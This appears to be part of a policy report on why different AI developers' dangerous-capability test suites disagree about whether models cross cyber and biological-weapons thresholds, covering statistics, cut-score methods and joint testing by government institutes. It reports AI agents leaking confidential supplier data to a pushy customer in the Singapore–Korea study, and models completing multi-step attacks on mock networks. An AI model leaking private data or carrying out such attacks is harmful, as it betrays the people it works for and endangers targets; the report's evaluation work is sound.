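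Even a careful study may test too few models to estimate the split rate precisely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares seven models on two mock networks that the institute built for AI models to attack. The attack takes 32 steps on the corporate network and seven on the industrial control system. If seven models gave a correlation of 0.9 between two suites, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.46 to 0.99. With cuts at the median, that interval corresponds to split rates from 6% to 35%.

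There is much more data on general benchmarks, and most of them agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five shared models for each pair, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 benchmarks across 96 model configurations (some of them the same model at different effort settings) and found a mean rank correlation of 0.79. If each benchmark's threshold were set at its median score, two benchmarks with a correlation between 0.73 and 0.79 would disagree on between a fifth and a quarter of models.

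Measures that combine many results can agree more closely. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares Epoch AI's capability index with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation across 53 models was 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96). With the threshold at the median, that correlation corresponds to a split rate of about 12% (9% to 15%).

Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge also depend heavily on general ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) examined 100 models with published weights and included WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. The sign is negative because Ai2 counted a lack of dangerous knowledge as success. If two suites each had a correlation of 0.89 with general ability and had nothing else in common, they would correlate at 0.89² = 0.79. Two suites could therefore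 appear to agree about biological weapons mainly because both measure general ability.

The closest evidence on cybersecurity is less encouraging. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of similar tasks from different benchmarks. In one pair, models had to rate the severity of software flaws, and in the other, they had to identify who was behind an attack. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for identifying attackers.

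For jointly normal scores with cuts at the median, the split rate is (1 − tau)/2, so these figures correspond to 36% and 38%. Both are very uncertain. With ten models, tau has a standard error of about 0.25 when two tests are unrelated, so neither tau is clearly different from zero. Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to scoring rules, such as whether an answer could earn partial credit and whether another name for the same hacking group counted as correct. These tasks test analysts' knowledge, so a suite that makes models carry out attacks might give different results.

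*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on biology and chemistry using several methods. One measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In another, an AI model scored longer answers for how useful they would be to someone trying to cause harm. One developer could reasonably choose the first method and another developer the second to test for the same danger. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two methods was only 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.85. Noisy scoring probably explains part of this weak correlation. When five other AI judges scored a sample of the longer answers, their average ranking of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.78 with the original judge's.

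The multiple-choice scores agree better across subjects. The biology and chemistry scores that Jin and colleagues published have a correlation of 0.80, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.94. If a regulator set the threshold at the median score for each subject, four of the 12 models would be above it in one subject but not the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would be above it only in biology, and Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 only in chemistry. Two biology tests would probably agree more often than a biology test and a chemistry test, since they cover the same subject.

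### Why correlations fall among the strongest models

Most of these correlations come from groups that include both weak and strong models. Almost any two tests will rank a model from 2026 above one from 2023, and many such comparisons produce a high correlation. Regulators mostly have to compare strong models with each other. Among these, the differences in ability are smaller, but the noise and the differences in content between the tests are as large as before, so the correlation is lower, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

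If *ρ* is the correlation in the whole group and *u* is the subgroup's standard deviation on suite 1 as a fraction of the whole group's, the correlation in the subgroup is about

*ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

Suppose the correlation *ρ* is 0.9 in the whole group. It falls to about 0.72 in a subgroup half as spread out, and to about 0.46 in one a quarter as spread out. With cuts in the middle of each subgroup, the split rate rises from 14% to about 24% in the first subgroup and 35% in the second. The suites and the models haven't changed. The rate rises because leaving out the models far from the cuts removes agreements but hardly any splits.

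Jin and colleagues' results show how much a few weak models can affect the correlation between suites. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku had the three lowest scores in both subjects. Without them, the correlation between biology and chemistry scores falls from 0.80 to 0.16. The interval for the remaining nine models is wide, from −0.56 to 0.75, and no longer rules out a correlation of zero.

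Benchmark scores are also less correlated among stronger models in larger samples. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) estimated how many independent dimensions a set of benchmarks measures. For six benchmarks on a public leaderboard, the estimate was 1.88 for all 458 models and 2.86 for the top half. These figures imply a root-mean-square correlation between benchmarks of 0.66 (interval 0.63 to 0.69) for all models and 0.47 (0.43 to 0.51) for the top half. On a set of 12 benchmarks, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.37. Part of this fall comes from choosing the top half by average score. A model that makes the top half despite a poor result on one benchmark must have done well on others, which lowers the correlations. But regulators also tend to choose which models to examine by overall ability, so the same effect would apply to the models they examine.

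The correlation between two tests can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) compares MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Across models of very different sizes, scores on the two had a correlation of about 0.5. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the correlation was −0.68. Larger models were better at both, but among models of similar size, those better at mathematics tended to be worse at the stories.

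Release dates have a similar effect to size. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main dimension of the benchmark scores. If date also explains half the variation on each of two suites with a correlation of 0.79, the correlation among models released at the same time would be (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58. The split rate at the median would then be 30% instead of 21%.

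The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. When Zhu adjusted for date, the main dimension's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for the size of the fall included zero. Zhu reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size instead, and that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the average correlation across four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 0.43 among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is consistent with the others.

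Saturated tests make disagreement more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 13 models' scores on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. The scores range from 48.3% to 61%, and the top five are within one percentage point of each other. Even with 1,000 independent questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the top five would be largely due to chance. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

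According to Epoch AI, many of the cybersecurity benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview were nearly saturated and hid a large gap in the models' ability to exploit software flaws. Newer benchmarks then revealed the gap. A developer still using an old suite and one using a new suite could easily have disagreed about which of the two models had crossed a threshold.

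Two suites for the same capability should agree more closely than two general benchmarks on different subjects, so the lowest of these correlations probably underestimate that agreement. For strong models of similar age, a reasonable guess is a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8. If the cuts were aligned and in the middle of that group, the suites would disagree on between a fifth and a third of its models.

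### How to measure the split rate directly

These guesses would be unnecessary if developers ran their suites on the same models and counted how often the results disagreed. A useful study would need models near the threshold from several developers, and both teams would have to test every model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) show that complete results are feasible for simple tests. They put more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. A study should record individual answers as well as total scores, because they found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart, even though the models in a typical pair differed on more than 1,000 questions.

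Each team should test every model twice, with fresh tasks the second time, so that the researchers can see how often a suite disagrees with itself. For a single model, let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the chances that suite 1 and suite 2 each give different verdicts on two testings. If the errors are independent, the chance of a split between the suites is exactly

(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/2 + (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

The average of *S*₁ and *S*₂ is the disagreement caused by noise. Differing content and misaligned cuts add the squared term, which is zero only if the model has the same chance of an "above" verdict on both suites. The relationship also holds for a group of models if researchers average each term over the group.

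Suppose the study tests 40 models twice on each suite. The two results from suite 1 fall on opposite sides of the threshold for five models, and the two from suite 2 do so for seven, so results from the same suite disagree 15% of the time on average. Each model also provides four comparisons between the suites, because either result from suite 1 can be paired with either result from suite 2. The results disagree in 40 of these 160 comparisons, or 25%. Disagreement is therefore ten percentage points more common between the suites than within them.

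Suppose also that 34 of the 40 splits have suite 1 above and suite 2 below. The researchers could then raise the cut on suite 1 until both suites flagged the same share of models, and count again. If 32 splits remained, or 20%, about five of the original 25 percentage points would come from misaligned cuts, another five from differing content, and 15 from noise. In that case the developers should move a cut, which takes almost no effort, and add tasks. Rewriting the suites to cover the same skills would help less.

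Each team could also run the other's tasks with its own scaffold to find out whether the tasks or the testers caused the remaining differences. The teams would need to agree in advance on how much computing power a model could use in each attempt. UK AISI found that models got further through its mock networks as they used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau, so a larger budget would in effect lower the threshold. Saving the models' raw answers, as Berriche and colleagues recommend, would let the teams correct a scoring fault without retesting the models.

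The researchers should also fix the cuts, the list of models and the method of analysis before they see any scores. Otherwise they could choose cuts that happened to make the suites agree. Zhu set a good precedent by fixing numerical criteria for four hypotheses in advance. One part of a hypothesis required a fall of at least 15 percentage points, and Zhu reported the actual fall of 14.9 points as a failure.

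The number of models would limit the precision more than the number of tasks. If the suites disagreed on 10 of 40 models, each compared once, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate would run from about 13% to 41%. Narrowing it to five points either side of 25% would take nearly 300 models. Testing each model repeatedly would help by giving an estimate of how often the suites disagree on that model, but it could not show whether they would agree on models with other strengths. Several developers would have to contribute models, because related versions of the same few would be a poor substitute for varied ones.

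## Where each suite puts its cut score

Two developers can start from the same written threshold and end up with different cut scores, because the score can't be calculated from the wording. Exam boards call choosing a cut score standard setting. James and Stone's *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* describes it as "an evaluative decision" that measurement can inform but cannot make. A board that lowers its pass mark should know which knowledge it no longer requires and whether that is acceptable. A developer should likewise know what a model just below its cut score could still do.

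### Judging each task

A common way to set a cut score is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates to get a cut score. The panel uses the average of its experts' cut scores.

Suppose a suite has 50 hacking tasks, and three security experts imagine a model that can only just automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies. They estimate its chance of solving each kind of task:

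| Expert | 15 easy tasks | 20 medium tasks | 15 hard tasks | Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 33 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 23.5 |

The three experts' average is 28.3, so a model has to solve 29 tasks to be above the cut. But the experts differ by almost ten tasks, and another panel would probably choose a different cut. If its members varied as much as these experts, the difference between the two panels' cuts would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 tasks, which is more than the standard error of 3.5 tasks in the first section's example. With panels of 12, the standard deviation would be about 1.9 tasks.

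Boards often let panellists discuss and revise their estimates. Discussion makes the members of one panel agree, but it does not necessarily bring two panels closer together. James and Stone object to repeated rounds that merely bring in outside norms.

The method is harder to use for AI because nobody has experience with a borderline model the way teachers do with students who barely pass. Experts may also misjudge how hard tasks are for models, as the question writers in the NIST study did.

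### Comparing groups above and below the threshold

The contrasting-groups method starts with candidates whom judges have already classified using other evidence, and looks for the score that best separates the two groups. Suppose experts watch ten older models attack a realistic copy of a company's network for several weeks. They judge that six lack the dangerous capability and four have it. The models then take the 50-task suite:

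- **Lack the capability:** 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 31
- **Have the capability:** 27, 33, 36, 41

A cut score of 27 flags all four dangerous models but also flags the harmless one that scored 31. Raising the cut to 33 avoids flagging any harmless model but misses the dangerous one that scored 27. Each cut misclassifies one model, so two developers with the same data could reasonably choose cuts six tasks apart, depending on which error they consider worse.

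The judges can disagree too. If a second panel decided that the model scoring 27 had succeeded only by a lucky guess, it would move that model to the other group, and a cut of 33 would then separate the groups perfectly.

This method needs models that are already known to be dangerous, and none may exist for a new threshold. Developers can compare models with people instead, but a person who scores 30 on a suite may have very different abilities from a model with the same score.

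### How developers choose a cut

Some tests are meant only to rule a capability out. The sample report in *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets its cut at 60%, the average score of science undergraduates on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Real laboratory work is probably much harder, so a model that does worse than these students almost certainly cannot give expert help with it.

Developers deliberately set a rule-out cut below the score that best matches the threshold. If one developer uses a rule-out cut of 60% and another estimates that the threshold corresponds to 85%, the first will not rule out a model that scores 75%, while the second will place it below the threshold. These results are compatible, because the first only establishes that the model needs more testing. A regulator who recorded "not ruled out" as "above" would wrongly count them as a disagreement.

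Other developers compare models with human experts. Experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Anterola and colleagues list scores of roughly 30% for GPT-4o, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5. A cut at the expert average would put all three above the threshold, but OpenAI placed GPT-4o below High. A higher cut could be justified because a model that beats experts on written questions may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

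The format of the test also matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare two versions of the virology test. When models had to pick a single correct answer, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When they had to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A cut of 50% would put both models above the threshold in the easier format and both below it in the harder one. (The question sets also differed slightly.)

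Anthropic has used a cut score based on trials that compare the plans people write with and without a model's help. According to Anterola and colleagues, it preregistered a cut of a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, but the samples were small, so a repeat of the trial could easily have put Opus 4.5 above 2.

Developers can also reach an overall judgement without stating a cut score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on research and outside advice. In August 2026, OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra using expert assessments and several days of internal tests. This approach lets experts discount a flawed test or notice a danger that no test covers, but outsiders cannot tell what scores would have changed the verdict.

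It can also be unclear whether the threshold or the verdict came first. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, read literally, might already cover many models, because they gave "significant help" to capable teams. It considered this reading too literal and placed Claude Opus 4.7 below the threshold. Anthropic's current wording is narrower and requires a model to replace expertise that perhaps only a few hundred specialists have, measured against what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it changed the wording to fit its judgement.

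### What published reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM standard to check three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, even partly.

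Reporting on individual tests was less complete. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the companies specified what results would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but used them internally. Anthropic published a cut score for each benchmark but did not explain how it combined the results, which can determine the verdict. A model with an even chance of passing each of four independent tests has a 94% chance of being placed above the threshold if it only has to pass one, and a 6% chance if it has to pass all four.

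The reports also lacked example questions and full details of elicitation. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. But on the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than Gemini.

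Some of these omissions may have been justified, since example questions could help attackers or leak into training data. STREAM allows developers to redact sensitive details or have an independent party vouch for them. It grades only how well a company reports its tests, so a poor test could get full marks. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies published too little for a useful comparison.

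Company policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 policies on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that has not decided this has little basis for choosing one cut score over another. The European code of practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires signatories to explain how their thresholds guide decisions.

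Reporting has improved somewhat since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Anterola and colleagues praise OpenAI for judging GPT-5.5 in April 2026 against criteria it had set in advance. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards relate to each other, and it aims to have outsiders review them. Readers can therefore learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but they can learn less about where it puts its cut score because its policy no longer names the tests that decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

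### Three companies' wording on cyberattacks

Even a perfect method of setting cuts would not make verdicts match if the written thresholds described different things. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Threshold | What puts a model above it | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | None |
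| OpenAI Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |
| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic's main policy | No threshold | None |

If a model can automate attacks on well-defended companies, but those companies use similar models to fix their software first, the model may not add enough harm to meet Google DeepMind's threshold. It could still meet OpenAI's High threshold, which depends only on what a model can do.

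This comparison still broadly held in early December 2026. It uses the September 2025 version of Google's framework, but the April 2026 version still defines critical levels by their potential for severe harm. OpenAI's wording is the most likely to change, since the company was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a second description of cyber risk, which refers to attackers' barriers to entry and the impact of their attacks.

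An earlier version of Anthropic's main policy described a dangerous cyber capability but left the threshold undecided. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, and later versions have not restored it. Anthropic's separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, written for California's law, does cover cyber offence in its tiered system for evaluating capabilities. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test for offensive cyber capabilities.

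Anthropic also doesn't need a threshold in its main policy to act on the risk. In November it delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### One threshold or two

Companies can respond differently to their models without disagreeing about test results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with two models released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AISI's 32-step attack on a mock corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing in it, and more testing could not have changed that.

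To tell whether two developers use different thresholds, a regulator can ask whether they would still give a model different verdicts if both knew everything about it, including the harm it would cause. If so, their thresholds differ; if not, the different verdicts came from their tests or cut scores.

Regulators could check this cheaply with written cases. They might describe an imaginary model that can break into half of all mid-sized companies but would add only $100 million of damage a year, and ask each developer whether the model crosses its threshold. Nobody would run a test, so any disagreement would come from how the developers interpreted their thresholds. A dozen cases with different combinations of capability and harm would show where the interpretations differ.

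Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research could classify the same progress differently, even if both require the same total gain. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the usual pace, measured over a year, while OpenAI's requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several months" means three and the usual pace is the 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold requires 24 months' worth of progress in 12 months, and OpenAI's requires 15 months' worth in three. Both amount to 12 extra months of progress. But a company that moved at three times the usual pace for a year would meet Anthropic's threshold and not OpenAI's.

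Anterola and colleagues applied a similar calculation to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The model scored 16 points higher than one released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, which is more than double but well short of five times. The speedup alone does not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the acceleration.

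### A common minimum threshold

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would base their common minimum threshold on the harm a model is expected to add if released under given conditions. This would express OpenAI's capability-based thresholds and Google DeepMind's harm-based one in the same unit.

Their cyber proposal has several levels. A model reaches the lowest if its success rate on the whole 32-step attack is above zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The testing software and the number of attempts are fixed in advance. They chose "above zero" because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, and because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Higher levels would cover finding software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

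To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. A model is therefore more likely to cross the threshold if it gets more attempts. One that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Two teams that each made ten attempts would agree about this model only 52% of the time. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would take three successes in ten, so GPT-5.5's two would not have been enough.

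The paper also estimates the harm in dollars. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and estimates that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level.

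These figures depend heavily on the paper's assumptions. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, and the estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The paper acknowledges this weakness and does not base the minimum threshold on the dollar estimate. It uses the 32-step attack to place models above or below the threshold, and the harm estimate to explain why that placement matters.

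For AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the trend for at least three months. This is close to OpenAI's wording, and they regard it as the least demanding standard that all three companies could accept. In the example of progress at three times the usual pace for a year, the company would have no obligations under this standard, although Anthropic's threshold would already apply.

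They do not propose a number for biological weapons because measurement is difficult, even though the companies' wording is most alike there. All three companies describe, in different terms, help for people with limited skills or resources. Modern attacks of this kind are so rare that nobody can check predictions against past attempts. Written tests of knowledge are often saturated, and no single test covers the whole process, is widely accepted and still leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

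The paper instead describes what a future threshold would require. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and simulations would combine their estimates. The gains would have to come from the hardest practical stages, because better answers to questions that models already answer well might not make an attack more likely to succeed. These expert estimates do not yet exist.

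### Common thresholds or each company's own

Developers have reasons to prefer their own thresholds. A shared test can become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the 32-step attack, and by April Mythos Preview was succeeding in most of its attempts. A minimum set at the first success would no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Developers might also train their models on a shared test, and any flaw in it would affect every company's verdict. A company can replace its own tests sooner than a shared one.

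A company that chooses its own threshold can choose a lenient one. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared minimum. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Anthropic argues that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence.

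For cyberattacks, a common minimum seems worthwhile, but developers need not all use the same suite. A regulator could keep the mock network as a reference test and have each developer run it alongside its own suite on models near the minimum. The developer would then set its cut score at the score matching the minimum on the reference test. This would align the suites at that point while keeping different tests, whose results might reveal mistakes in one another.

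A common cut score for biological weapons tests would be premature. Regulators could still require each developer to publish its cut score, the reasons for it and the results that would have changed its verdict. Developers that already set indicative thresholds, as OpenAI does, would mostly be publishing decisions they have already made.

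## What happens when two teams test the same model

Government institutes have compared their test results on the same models since 2024, mostly for capabilities that are not dangerous. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and transcripts, the institutes traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answer and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the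 British 94.8%.

A reading test with some unanswerable questions produced a wider gap, and this time there was no fault to correct. The British team gave basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time on its prompt, and the model scored 82.7. With a threshold of 80, only the American team would have placed the model above it. The British and American margins of error were 0.4 points or less, so more questions would not have closed the gap. If this had been a dangerous capability, the American score would have been the best guide to what the model could do, because the other two teams had brought out less of its ability.

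### Twelve office tasks in Singapore and Korea

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much fuller comparison, carried out jointly by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. The institutes tested whether AI agents doing ordinary office work disclose information that they should keep private. Such leakage is not a dangerous capability, and nobody in the scenarios attacks the agent. But the study is useful for research on split verdicts because it tested the same models in repeated runs with two independently built sets of testing software.

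Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12. In one from Singapore, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a remark about possibly suing the other company, and the agent may share this remark only with its own side. In one from Korea, the agent moves configuration files from a private code repository to a public one and must leave out the passwords and keys in them. Every scenario had a list of yes/no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and some for handling the data safely.

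The institutes used the same three agent models, called A, B and C, and the same criteria. They also used the same fourth model to play the human user and to judge the results. They built the rest separately:

| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Its own | Built on Inspect, an open-source testing framework |
| Office tools | Simulated or run locally | Live or run locally |
| Contact with the user | Direct conversation | The agent calls a tool to ask a question |
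| Limit on a run | 60 steps | 150 messages |

Each institute ran each model ten times on each scenario, for 720 runs in all. The strictest measure was the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety. The institutes set no thresholds, so the table below applies hypothetical ones of 10%, 25% and 50% to that share. The resulting verdicts are this report's calculations, not the institutes'.

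| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Cut of 10% | Cut of 25% | Cut of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | Both above | Both below | Both below |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | Both above | Both above | **Split** |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | Both above | **Split** | Both below |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | Both above | Both below | Both below |
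| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | Both above | Both above | Both below |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | Both above | Both below | Both below |

The two institutes disagree in two of the 18 pairs of verdicts, or 11%. The choice of these three cuts matters little, since the average over every cut from 10% to 60% is about 12%. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order on each set of scenarios.

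The two splits have different causes. Model C needed 15 successful runs out of 60 to reach the 25% cut, and it had 14 in Singapore and 16 in Korea. If those were its true success rates, a repeat of the study would split the verdicts only about half the time, and sometimes the institutes' verdicts would be reversed. Model B needed 30 successful runs to reach the 50% cut, and it had 35 in Singapore and 21 in Korea. Under the same assumption, a repeat would split the verdicts about nine times in ten. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Model B's less than 1% of the time in a single comparison, or about 5% of the time in at least one of six.

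### Where model B lost its lead

Model B scored lower in Korea almost entirely because it made more mistakes on the task. On the Singapore scenarios, it handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but it did the task fully correctly in 35 of Singapore's runs and only 21 of Korea's. The difference was smaller on individual correctness criteria. B met 292 of 320 in Singapore and 274 in Korea, a difference of less than six percentage points. Because one missed criterion is enough to fail a run, 18 more misses led to 14 fewer successful runs. A developer that scores each run as all or nothing should expect small differences in set-up to have large effects.

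The share of fully correct runs is the closest thing in this study to a capability score, and the institutes agreed less on it. On the Singapore scenarios, B scored highest of the three models in Singapore's tests, with 58.3%, and lowest in Korea's, with 35.0%. With a 50% threshold, the institutes would disagree about both B and C, although C only just counts as above it in Singapore's tests, with exactly 50.0%.

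Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the two set-ups to see the same problem under different conditions, so their results cannot show which difference made B do worse. Mistakes by the AI judge may have contributed. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs, and for B on the Singapore scenarios they disputed two of 61 judgements in Korea's runs and none in Singapore's. To find the cause, the institutes could swap one component at a time, for example by having Singapore's agent use Korea's tool for asking questions.

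On the Korean scenarios, the institutes' counts of fully successful runs were closer than their percentages. Model A had 12 at each institute, B had 20 in Singapore and 19 in Korea, and C had 10 in Singapore and 11 in Korea. The percentages differ more because Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached its step limit, while Korea excluded none.

That rule matters more for the share of correctness criteria met, where C scored 89.7% in Singapore and 74.2% in Korea. If Singapore had counted C's eight excluded runs as meeting no criteria, C's score there would have been 79.0%. The same change would have widened the gap for model A from about four points to nine. Two teams could therefore disagree about a model because one counts an unfinished attempt as a failure and the other excludes it.

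The institutes did reproduce some specific findings. In a scenario about a late delivery, a pushy customer asks for suppliers' names and prices. Models A and C nearly always gave the customer a correct update, but they were never fully safe in Singapore's runs and were fully safe in at most a fifth of Korea's. Model B met every safety criterion at both institutes. Either team would have given a regulator the same answer about which models leak information under pressure.

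### An earlier round with a wider gap

The two institutes had published an earlier round in January 2026, with 11 scenarios and a somewhat different set of models, also called A, B and C. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these shares of fully correct and safe runs:

| Model in the earlier round | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
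| A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C | 2.1% | 0% |

With the same hypothetical cuts, the institutes disagreed on two of the three models at 10%, on one at 25% and on none at 50%. In all three disagreements, out of nine comparisons, Singapore placed the model above the cut and Korea placed it below. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order. Misaligned cuts produce this pattern, and moving one cut would remove the disagreements. For example, a 5% cut in Korea classifies these models the same way as a 25% cut in Singapore.

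Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding. Korea's version seems to have been much harder to complete. Of model C's 110 runs, 41 reached the limit in Korea and 13 in Singapore. A weak agent can look safe in such a test because it gets stuck before the step where it might leak anything. In Korea, 82% of the safety criteria for C did not apply for this reason, compared with 26% in Singapore.

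The gaps were much smaller by June, which suggests that working together helped. But the institutes had also changed the models and some of the scenarios, so better alignment of the two set-ups may explain only part of the improvement.

### Hacking challenges and human judges

An exercise by a wider network of government institutes came closer to testing dangerous capabilities. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the British, Australian and European Commission teams tested two models, E and F, on two collections of capture-the-flag challenges. The teams first agreed on a standard set-up, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the scores.

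The choice of challenges mattered most. In one set of runs, model E solved 67.5% of one collection and 10.5% of the other, and model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. If two developers each used a different collection and set the threshold at 30%, one would place both models above it and the other would place both below.

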